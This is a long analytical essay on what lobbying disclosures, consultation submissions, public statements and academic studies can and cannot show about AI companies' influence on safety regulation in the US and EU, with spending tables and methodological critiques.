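OpenAI's letter to Newsom shows what the company asked for but not what it spent on lobbying. Lobbying disclosures have to include the money and the subjects lobbied on, but lobbyists rarely have to say which side they took.

### Who reports what

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 governs federal lobbying disclosure. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, a lobbying firm must register a client if it expects more than $3,500 from that client in a quarter. For a company with its own lobbyists, the threshold is about $16,000 a quarter. Both then file quarterly LD-2 reports, which list the lobbyists, the money, the issues, and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. People who spend less than a fifth of the time they work for a client on lobbying don't have to register, so a former official who mostly gives strategic advice may never appear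 in these reports.

California and New York keep their own registers. In the European Union, organisations update their entries in the Transparency Register once a year. Registration is voluntary, but senior officials generally won't meet unregistered lobbyists. The European Commission separately publishes records of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists.

| Record | Who files, and how often | Does it name the bill? | The position? | The official? |
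|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal LD-2 | Lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists, quarterly | Often, but a general subject may be enough | No | Only the chamber or agency |
| California reports | Lobbying firms and the organisations that employ lobbyists, quarterly | Yes | No | Only the agency |
| New York reports | Lobbyists every two months, clients twice a year | Yes | Not required in 2025 | The person or body lobbied |
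| EU Transparency Register | Registered organisations, yearly | The main proposals they follow | No | No |
| Commission's meeting lists | The Commission, usually within weeks | Sometimes, as the subject of the meeting | Not in the list itself | Yes |

The Commission's lists are the best of these for studying access. Corporate Europe Observatory used them to count 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone had 10, almost as many as all of civil society. The count shows who met officials, but not what they asked for or whether the officials agreed. It also leaves out contacts with people who aren't Commission officials, such as the independent experts who later drafted the Code of Practice.

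### What the companies spent

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter.

| Company | 2025, for comparison | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.9 million in the whole year | $1.29 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $360,000 in January–March | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
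| OpenAI | No quarter above $1 million | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The first-quarter figures for Anthropic (2026) and Nvidia (2026) come from their LD-2 reports, and OpenAI's comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, compiled the second-quarter figures. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The 2025 comparisons for Nvidia come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, those for Anthropic from LegiList (a site that republishes federal filings), and those for OpenAI from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

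Nvidia seems to have slightly outspent Anthropic in the third quarter, but the two companies use different definitions of lobbying. Anthropic counts only what the federal lobbying law covers, while Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, which also includes lobbying state legislatures and appealing to the public. Some of Nvidia's $2.15 million may therefore have paid for activities that Anthropic would not have counted.

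The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the three companies' third-quarter total at $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, but the figures the companies declared add up to only $5.79 million. Accounting methods can't explain the gap, although Infobae blames them, because they affect what each company declares and not how the declared figures add up. POGO may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, which would count the same money twice because a company is supposed to include those firms' fees in its own total.

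The older technology companies still spend much more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet $4.1 million and Microsoft $2.6 million, according to Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Meta spent $5.8 million, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million in the third quarter of 2025. These companies also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and content moderation, so their totals are a poor guide to how much they care about AI rules.

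Andreessen Horowitz began lobbying more recently, spending $120,000 when it first registered in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Two years later, its quarterly spending passed $1 million for the first time, TipRanks reports.

Trade associations make lobbying disclosures harder to interpret because they report under their own names, and their LD-2 filings don't show which members wanted the lobbying. Nvidia, for example, lists TechNet among its memberships, and TechNet was one of the groups that objected to parts of SB 53. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, spent $19.8 million in the second quarter of 2025, more than any other lobbying client, according to KVIA's *Pharma industry and Ballard Partners dominate the lobbying space in second quarter* (2025), but that total covers every subject the Chamber works on.

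### How much of the money is about AI?

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in Washington in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent on a year earlier.

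These figures are inconsistent with each other. If $53 million was a 36 per cent rise, the figure for early 2025 was about $39 million, so the $37.2 million at the end of that year couldn't have been a record. Both figures come from Bloomberg Government analyses, which presumably counted different things, so they should not be plotted as a single trend.

"AI-related" also covers many clients who have nothing to do with frontier developers. In 2023, according to Axios, the clients that listed AI included Coca-Cola, Nike and the main American sports leagues. The Recording Industry Association of America lobbied on the use of AI in creative work. AARP, which represents older Americans, spent $3.9 million on lobbying in one quarter and listed age discrimination by AI hiring tools among its subjects. Some of these groups probably wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

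Counts of lobbyists have the same problem. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered in Washington, had reported working on AI issues. It counted data centres and self-driving vehicles as AI issues. The report claims that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The count can't show this, because it doesn't separate lobbyists who fought a safety rule from those who wanted planning permission for a data centre.

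### Microsoft's $60,000

In the last quarter of 2024, Microsoft paid $60,000 to West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm now called S3 Group. Cain Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* uses the report on this work to show how little a reader can learn from it about spending on AI.

Three lobbyists worked for Microsoft. One had worked for Democrats including Senator Amy Klobuchar, one had spent eight years with the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell, and one had spent five years at the Justice Department. Under a single heading, they reported lobbying on emerging technologies, AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They listed antitrust policy and two patent bills elsewhere in the disclosure.

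Let *x* be the part of the fee that paid for lobbying on AI. The report establishes only that

$0 < *x* ≤ $60,000

*x* could be close to zero, if the lobbyists mentioned AI once at the end of a meeting about privacy, or the whole fee, if they talked about AI at every meeting and listed the other subjects as a precaution. The $60,000 is also approximate, because firms round to the nearest $10,000.

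Splitting the fee evenly among the listed subjects doesn't give a real estimate of the amount spent on AI, because the result depends on how the lobbyists wrote their list. Dividing the fee among the seven subjects under the main heading gives about $8,600 for AI. Adding antitrust and the two patent bills makes ten subjects and reduces the figure to $6,000. The subjects also overlap, since antitrust policy can be about AI.

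Collecting more reports doesn't solve this. A hundred reports like West Front's would show only that Microsoft had spent between almost nothing and $6 million lobbying on AI. The amount it spent lobbying on safety requirements would be even harder to estimate, since the lobbyists listed AI without saying which AI policies they discussed.

### Searching for the wrong word

Hillier downloaded federal filings and sorted them by keyword to see who lobbied on which AI issues. One of his categories was safety, a word that can mean keeping harmful content away from children or stopping an AI system from acting against its makers' intentions. A large technology company might well lobby on both, and a search for "safety" groups the two kinds of lobbying together.

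Hillier's search for filings about federal preemption of state AI laws was less successful. Nearly all the filings it found were about other issues, mostly rules for financial institutions. Preemption became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025, and many of the reports in his data were from before then.

A report for the first quarter of 2026 by the American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, shows how a keyword search can match irrelevant entries and miss relevant ones. The association lobbied on preemption in pesticide law and on the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate, so a search for "preemption" or "safety" would match those entries. It also lobbied on AI preemption but called it "the AI moratorium", so a search for "AI preemption" would miss that entry.

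In that entry, the association also listed the moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate had removed it from that bill in July 2025, at least six months before the period the report covers. Someone most likely copied the entry from an earlier report. If so, the lobbyists may not have worked on a listed subject that quarter, even if the report identifies it correctly.

Despite these problems, Hillier draws some conclusions about the volume of lobbying. He thinks the large technology companies dominate the information that reaches congressional staff, and that Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups lobby consistently on export controls, copyright and safety. The claim about consistent lobbying is safer, because repeated entries in the disclosures are enough to support it. Showing that the large companies dominate would require knowing what other information the staff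 received and whether they paid attention to it. Hillier calls his results mixed, and they came from a few hours' work. Counting filings also exaggerates the role of companies that hire many lobbying firms, since each firm files its own report.

### Linking the money to a bill

A disclosure that names a bill doesn't always make clear which part of it the client lobbied on. According to KVIA, 2,145 clients reported lobbying on the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in the second quarter of 2025. The bill was almost 1,000 pages long and covered taxes, Medicaid and immigration. A hospital association that listed it was probably concerned with Medicaid. The AI moratorium was a tiny part of the bill, although Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) says preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025.

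Lobbying on New York's RAISE Act is far more informative because the bill deals only with safety duties for developers of frontier models. *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending in the state on bills like this one. A researcher can therefore connect both companies to a particular safety requirement, which West Front's report doesn't allow for Microsoft. If a company lobbied on several bills, the amount it spent on the RAISE Act is still unknown, but the list of bills is public.

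The records also help establish when companies lobbied. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), which uses data from the state's lobbying commission, reports that several large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025. Legislators had passed the RAISE Act the month before, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to sign or veto it. Any lobbying Anthropic did on the act after registering therefore came too late to affect that vote, but it could still have influenced the governor's decision or amendments.

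The spending records don't show what Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic wanted, because a company that asked Hochul for a veto could have filed the same report as one that asked her to sign. She signed a revised version, but the records don't show who suggested the changes. The list of companies is still useful because researchers can look for their letters to the governor or request them under the state's freedom of information law.

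### Position and influence

Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act, an export control bill, in early 2026. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists the bill's number and "matters related to export controls and model distillation" (distillation means training one model on the output of another). Nvidia lists the same bill under semiconductor trade. Amodei has backed a ban on selling powerful Nvidia chips to China, which would cost Nvidia a great deal, so the companies were probably on opposite sides. If so, adding their spending together to measure "industry pressure" would combine lobbying for the bill with lobbying against it.

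Much of the lobbying Nvidia reported was on export controls, which aren't safety requirements in the sense used here. Anthropic listed 16 entries under one heading, on subjects from health care to the census. The entry closest to safety requirements was "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could describe supporting an audit law, opposing it or asking about a definition.

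Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, supplied more than a third of the three companies' declared spending that quarter. This is hard to reconcile with a claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a non-profit that wants stronger AI safeguards. Infobae reports that he said all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability.

Spending is no better a measure of influence. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* points out that recent national AI policy has matched the interests of the companies that spent the most. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, for example, suited Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, which had all objected to a patchwork of state rules. But Trump may have wanted the same thing without their lobbying. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that, according to Amba Kak of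 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies lobby for government support as well as against regulation.

Companies can also spend more on lobbying because they are in trouble with the government. In June 2026, the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, near the end of what was then the company's most expensive lobbying quarter. The spending evidently did not prevent the halt. It may have helped to get the restrictions lifted afterwards, but Anthropic would have had good reason to lobby more whether or not it helped.

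Disclosures are more useful for finding entrenchment than the other two forms of resistance. A researcher can search for clients that listed a preemption bill or a limit on liability, then check their letters and testimony to see whether they supported it. Federal reports also list lobbyists' earlier government jobs, which helps researchers trace the revolving door. Three of Anthropic's seven lobbyists had held such jobs, including one who was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and one who left a congressional office in January 2026. Four of Nvidia's five lobbyists had also held government jobs, working for members of both parties.

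Disclosures reveal much less about delay. A lobbyist who asks for a five-year delay and one who asks for an immediate vote both report the same bill number. Disclosures reveal almost nothing about denial, because a lobbyist who tells a senator that the danger is imaginary can report the conversation as "issues related to artificial intelligence".

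## What do consultation submissions reveal?

A consultation submission provides some of the information that a lobbying disclosure leaves out. Its author usually takes a position and gives reasons for it, and sometimes drafts wording that officials could adopt. OpenAI's lobbying reports list its spending and the subjects it raised, but in a March 2025 submission to the White House, the company named the kind of state law it wanted the federal government to override and explained why.

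Organisations also choose what to say publicly. Google and Microsoft made some of their requests about Europe's Code of Practice in confidential papers, which became public only because campaigners obtained them. Organisations may also coordinate, so ten similar submissions can represent one opinion. Some companies are represented more than once in the same consultation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) went to the same White House consultation as separate submissions from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both helped found the Forum.

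Many of the people a rule would protect never respond to consultations. A job applicant rejected by a computer program may not know that the program exists, let alone that a government is asking for views on it. The number of submissions on each side is therefore a poor measure of public opinion.

### What European businesses asked for

In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked the public how it should regulate AI. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024), a peer-reviewed study, used the answers to compare what businesses and other organisations wanted.

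The Commission received 1,216 responses. Tallberg and colleagues dropped 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU, which left 505. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of these, about a quarter of them from the technology sector.

The researchers used two sets of six questions, which respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The first set asked about concerns, such as whether AI might endanger safety, discriminate or make decisions nobody can explain. The second asked about the importance of mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. The researchers averaged each organisation's answers to the first set to measure its concern about AI, and its answers to the second to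 measure its support for strict rules.

| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

These are the averages that the study's statistical model predicts for each group. Businesses were less worried than the others and wanted lighter rules, and both differences are statistically significant. But their score of 4.18 means that the typical business still considered mandatory requirements important.

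Technology businesses didn't differ clearly from other businesses in how strict they wanted the rules to be. They scored 4.06 and the others scored 4.22, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Technology businesses seemed about 0.4 points less concerned about AI, but the evidence for that is weak. Individual companies wanted similar rules to business associations.

A business's home country made some difference. Tallberg and colleagues rated the strength of each country's commercial AI sector from 0 to 10. Between the bottom and the top of that scale, businesses' predicted support for strict rules falls from about 4.4 to 4.1, and their concern falls from about 4.1 to 3.8. The gap between businesses and everyone else is wider where the sector is stronger. They had expected this, because businesses in those countries have more to gain from AI and other groups there have seen more of its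 problems.

The high scores partly reflect the wording of the questions. Hardly anyone would call "clear liability and safety rules" unimportant, and a company that wants a clear limit on its liability could give the same answer as a group representing victims. The written comments show the differences more clearly. CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability "would have a chilling effect on innovation", while PICUM, an NGO that works with undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider to check whether companies complied. Most of the other organisations also scored close to the maximum, so the questionnaire may have understated how much further they wanted to go.

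Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about applying their results beyond the organisations that took part, because nobody knows how representative those were. The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release and dealt with AI in general, so it can't show what companies think of a duty to report a frontier model's escape from a test environment. Still, the average concern was 3.92, so few of these businesses seem to have dismissed the risks they were asked about.

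### Disagreement within sectors

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, examines the position papers that organisations attached to their responses in the same consultation. As a thesis, it deserves less weight than the peer-reviewed study, but it is useful because organisations chose what to write about in their position papers, while the questionnaire limited them to the Commission's questions.

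Lake kept 326 of the 440 papers. He wrote rules to pick out sentences expressing a view on themes such as innovation, fundamental rights or the burden of regulation, and about 9 per cent of sentences qualified. Software then sorted the papers into six groups by the themes they stressed.

Companies and business associations wrote about 70 per cent of the papers in the group most concerned with legal certainty and workable compliance. But business organisations also wrote about 14.5 per cent of the papers in the group most concerned with fundamental rights. The largest group focused on standards, certification and oversight, and included papers from companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities. Lake concludes that the disagreement was not simply between industry and civil society.

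This is compatible with the peer-reviewed study, because businesses can want lighter rules on average even if many of them share an NGO's priorities. However, Lake's method records which themes a paper stresses and shows much less about its position on them. A patients' group that wants more clinical testing of medical AI and a manufacturer that wants less could both fall into his medical group. The thesis is therefore better evidence that organisations from different sectors cared about the same subjects than that they agreed about them.

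Lake also compared the papers with the final AI Act. The groups that stressed industry's concerns and innovation lost the most ground between the Commission's first policy paper and the Act. He is right not to treat this as a measure of influence, because any statute has to devote much of its text to duties and enforcement, no matter who lobbied.

### Three answers to the White House

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for views on its planned AI Action Plan. The government published 10,068 responses, according to the consultation's official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

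The request described the plan's purpose as sustaining American dominance in AI, and companies wrote their answers to fit that purpose. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, opened with a quotation from President Trump's executive order on the subject. Anthropic (2025) closed by telling the administration that it had "a tremendous opportunity to enable American dominance in AI".

The table compares these two submissions with one from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's position comes from its published summary, *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025).

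| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk acknowledged** | Frontier models worsen some national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Biological weapons and cyberattacks, with evidence from its own model | Misuse of AI, such as fraud; calls the basis for rules on model development "speculative fear" |
| **Binding duties sought** | None for safety; the federal partnership would be "purely voluntary" | Required testing, if evidence shows critical national security risks | Enforcement of existing laws against harmful uses, with new ones where there are gaps; no duties on how developers build models |
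| **Preemption** | Yes, from state rules on frontier model security | Not mentioned | The federal government should lead on AI models; states should police harmful conduct |
| **Liability** | Protection for companies that join the partnership | Not mentioned | People who break the law with AI should answer for it |
| **Testing** | Voluntary, with federal help and common standards | A federal programme to test powerful models, foreign or domestic | A national institute that gives startups and researchers evaluation tools |

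Google also supported preemption, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

All three wanted the government to support testing in some form, but only Anthropic said that the government might have to require it. A researcher who coded the three simply as for or against testing would miss this difference.

Lehane proposed that companies keep the government informed about AI risks and capabilities in exchange for classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier models. His example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

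The offer of classified intelligence is the best part of this proposal. A federal agency should be involved in testing because it knows things about weapons and foreign hackers that California's officials don't. But it could share that knowledge with developers while state safety laws stayed in force. A voluntary partnership on its own would be a form of delay, but using it to free companies from state duties is entrenchment, because Lehane proposed no federal duty to replace them.

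Lehane's August letter to Governor Newsom left open what a developer's safety agreement with a federal agency had to contain. In the submission five months earlier, he had asked Washington for much the same arrangement and made clear that it should be voluntary. That makes it less likely that the letter was just a badly worded request for an equally strict federal rule.

Anthropic's position is harder to classify. The company wrote that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that the government first needed to be able to produce and assess such evidence. This resembles the argument for waiting until more evidence is available. Yet Anthropic supplied some evidence itself, reporting that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development.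 It didn't say whether this was enough to justify a requirement, and it didn't oppose any existing proposal.

Anthropic was also cautious about disclosure, asking the government to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop and test models. After the White House published its plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called transparency standards one of the "crucial next steps", which sounds firmer, although a standard can be voluntary.

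Of the three, Ramaswamy and colleagues came closest to denial with the phrase "speculative fear", but they don't explain why the fear is speculative. Their main argument is about the remedy. They say that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law forbids using one to hurt people, and they think AI should be treated the same way. This is not quite right even for computers, which have to meet federal limits on radio interference. Computers are also a convenient example. Governments regulate how companies design aircraft and test medicines, because punishing a company afterwards doesn't help the people who were harmed.

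Their concern for startups, some of which have no lawyer, is more persuasive, but it supports exempting only small developers, which the state laws largely do.

### When a company changes its answer

Submissions are dated and signed, so they are useful for checking a company's later account of its views. The clearest change concerns liability. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote to the Illinois Senate to disown the liability safe harbour in SB 3444, and suggested that people had mistaken its silence about that clause for approval.

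But OpenAI had asked the White House for liability protections 14 months earlier, in a similar exchange for taking part in a safety scheme. Lehane didn't say whether he wanted to block lawsuits by victims or only penalties under state safety laws, so the two requests may have differed. Even so, the earlier request makes it harder to believe that OpenAI backed SB 3444 without wanting its main benefit.

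OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same White House office again that October, but mainly about energy for data centres, so its failure to repeat the request for preemption doesn't mean it had dropped the idea. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a later post from Andreessen Horowitz, asked Congress to design a federal framework that would protect people from AI-related harms while safeguarding innovation. The post is more explicit about legislation than the firm's March summary, but consistent with its earlier view that Washington should lead.

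### Leaving a risk out

A submission that doesn't mention a risk can look the same in a spreadsheet as one that denies it, since neither acknowledges the danger, but omission and denial are evidence of very different things.

Written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI, a forum on how to govern the technology, commonly omit existential risk. An advocate for stronger action on catastrophic AI risks searched all 1,534 submissions for particular phrases and reported that fewer than 1 per cent discussed it. A reader then pointed out that about 7 per cent, or roughly 107 submissions, raised concerns about losing control of AI. The advocate rechecked the submissions flagged for AI pursuing its own goals and found that only about ten described the danger as extinction, permanent disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence.

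Ten out of 1,534 is about 0.7 per cent, so the published figure is right for existential risk in this narrow sense. It does not measure concern about severe harm more broadly. More than 200 submissions, about 13 per cent, called for "red lines", meaning limits that AI must never cross. Some of the people calling for them may have had catastrophes in mind without using any of the search phrases, while others may have been thinking of mass surveillance.

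The advocate suspects that people who fear the worst are censoring themselves. A joint submission to an international consultation by around ten civil society organisations provides some evidence of this. Most of them had signed a public call for red lines on AI, but their submission did not name a single risk. According to the advocate, whose own organisation declined to sign, they left risks out because they worried that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole document. If so, a coder who labelled the submission as denial would record the opposite of their views.

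This can't explain most of the silence, though. An organisation that works on schools or internet access will naturally write about those, and may never have considered whether AI could escape human control.

Companies have similar reasons to leave things out. In OpenAI's submission to the White House, Lehane never mentioned the possibility of losing control of an AI system. Anthropic came close once, when it proposed a study of security measures to ensure "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which can act with little supervision. Yet the chief executives of both companies had signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The companies knew about such risks, but they probably saw little reason to raise them with an administration that had asked how to secure American dominance.

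Researchers should therefore record "not mentioned" separately from "disputed", as the table above does for Anthropic on preemption and liability. An omission means more when the government asked directly about the subject. If a legislature asks developers whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and one replies only with figures on job creation, that developer hasn't denied the risk, but the legislature has good reason to ask again.

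## What do public statements reveal, and do they match private conduct?

Executives choose what to talk about in speeches and interviews, and they know that customers, employees and investors will hear them. Their statements are good evidence of how a company wants people to see it. To check whether the company's conduct matches, a researcher needs a second source, such as a paper its staff sent to officials or the position it took on a particular bill.

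Researchers have also looked for patterns across the industry. One team counted tactics and arguments in news reports, and another interviewed people who work on AI policy.

### Tactics in the news

Birhane and colleagues sort their 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture into five categories.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions, economic threats to a government |
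| Conflicting involvement | 3 | The revolving door, officials who own shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through a consortium, recruiting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding a law, misinterpreting it, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Playing down harms, hyping a technology, complaining of unfair rules, funding research |

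Of the 249 instances counted in 100 news articles, the most common category was epistemic and discourse influence, meaning attempts to shape what people know and how they talk about AI. Elusion of law came next. Apparently, 17 articles described a company disregarding an existing law and 14 described one misinterpreting a law, on subjects such as competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

The team also recorded the arguments that companies and officials made against regulation, and found at least one such argument in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race, came third. Arguments about competitiveness appeared in 12 articles and complaints about inconsistent rules in seven. A few articles contained a clear argument for delay,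 that innovation should come first and regulation later.

Birhane and colleagues treat these arguments as ways to rationalise capture and don't test whether any were correct. They would count a company that rightly pointed out a conflict between two laws in the same way as one that invented the conflict.

The counts also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They drew 25 at random from 100 articles about regulation and capture that experts had deliberately collected and shared in a private forum. The 75 other articles they read came from a Google News search around four events: the EU's final negotiations over the AI Act, and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search produced about 24,600 results. The researchers kept only articles from Reuters, picked out the relevant ones by title and took a sample.

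| What the articles contained | Experts' articles (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 10 (40%) | 2 (3%) |
| Revolving door | 6 (24%) | 4 (5%) |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 6 (24%) | 10 (13%) |
| "Red tape" | 7 (28%) | 8 (11%) |
| No mechanism of capture | 0 | 11 (15%) |

Lobbying appears in 12 of the 100 articles. If the researchers had taken 75 articles from the experts and 25 from Reuters, and the rates had stayed the same, lobbying would have appeared in about 31. The combined figures therefore don't show how often AI companies lobby. The Reuters figures are better, but they show what one news agency thought worth reporting around four events, and they can't include lobbying that no reporter noticed.

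In the Reuters set, articles from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, up from two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more active, or reporters may have paid more attention.

Two members of the team coded each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. Exact matches are hard to reach when coders can choose several labels from a list of 27, but the lack of any overlap in a third of the articles suggests that the categories were hard to apply. For example, one coder classed Mistral's partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, as economic coercion of the German government, and the other didn't. The team then limited that category to explicit threats and removed the label from the partnership.

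The coders also settled their other disagreements by discussion, and dropped any label that one of them still thought the evidence didn't support. This probably removed some mistakes, but it also means that the 249 instances are the ones two colleagues could agree on after talking. Outsiders using the same codebook might get a very different number. Birhane and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their initial disagreements, which many researchers leave out.

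Some of the mechanisms aren't evidence of regulatory capture in the usual sense, where rules or regulators serve the industry. When a company breaks a privacy law, for example, the regulator may be about to fine it. If the company had captured the regulator, it would have less need to break the law.

The researchers say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs and can't show whether any tactic affected a regulation. Yet they conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth" of regulatory capture, and that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. Their data support the more cautious description. They also disclose that their laboratory's funders include the European AI & Society Fund, which supports civil society groups working on AI policy. Readers should know this, as they should know that technology companies fund ITIF, but it is no reason to reject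 the data.

The University of Edinburgh, one of the researchers' universities, says in its press release *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that all 100 articles came from around the four events, but only 75 did.

### Interviews with policy experts

Much lobbying takes place in conversations that nobody writes down or reports. To learn about it for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including one with a group. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks.

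They asked how the industry was influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. These were the channels that came up most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Using money or computing power to steer research | 10 |
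| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps the company | 9 |
| Status | Relying on officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and close ties with journalists | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews. The interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future began raising money, so the result would probably be different now.

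Public statements matter most for setting the agenda. One interviewee said that when companies announce voluntary safety policies, they essentially set the agenda for regulation, because officials then start from what the companies already do. Another said that companies hand-pick examples of responsible AI use to suggest that officials have less need to intervene. Wei and colleagues add that such announcements can be beneficial and that the companies may be sincere.

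Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried that it might in future, and most of them expected the result to be weak rules or none. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking the opposite, heavy rules that would crush its rivals. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter to newcomers when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

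The interviewees gave several explanations for why a company might call for regulation. It might want to protect public health and safety. It might want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money to comply. Or it might see a political advantage in supporting a rule while a rival's conduct is unpopular. The company would make the same public statement in each case, so the statement can't show which explanation is true.

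Interviews have limits that doing more of the same kind wouldn't fix. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table. A channel mentioned in 15 interviews isn't necessarily used more often, or to greater effect, than one mentioned in seven. Anonymity let the interviewees speak freely, but it also means no one can check their stories. One described dinners at which companies stretched the limits on gifts as far as they could, but readers can't find out which companies paid or who attended.

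The researchers also chose not to approach employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. That kept companies from using the study to promote themselves, but it also means outsiders are explaining the companies' motives. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and Wei and colleagues describe the coders' agreement as very high but give no figure.

They also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This would answer the question directly, but they base it on two news articles, one about OpenAI's lobbying in Europe, rather than on the interviews.

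### Documents obtained from governments

Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents that a public body holds. Unlike an interviewee's memory, a document shows exactly what a company asked for and when. Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024), in *Platform lobbying*, used such requests, along with the EU's Transparency Register, to study how companies tried to influence the Digital Services Act between 2019 and 2022. They group the companies' methods into five strategies:

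- access lobbying
- coalition building
- stakeholder mobilisation
- public relations
- funding

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, so the study is not evidence about AI safety rules. But the two laws went through the same institutions, and the strategies resemble those Wei's interviewees described in Washington. Gorwa and colleagues argue that earlier research paid too little attention to how particular institutions limit or help a company. A tactic that worked on the Digital Services Act in Brussels may therefore fail in Sacramento. A platform can also appeal to its users, while a company that sells an AI model mainly to other businesses has fewer people to mobilise.

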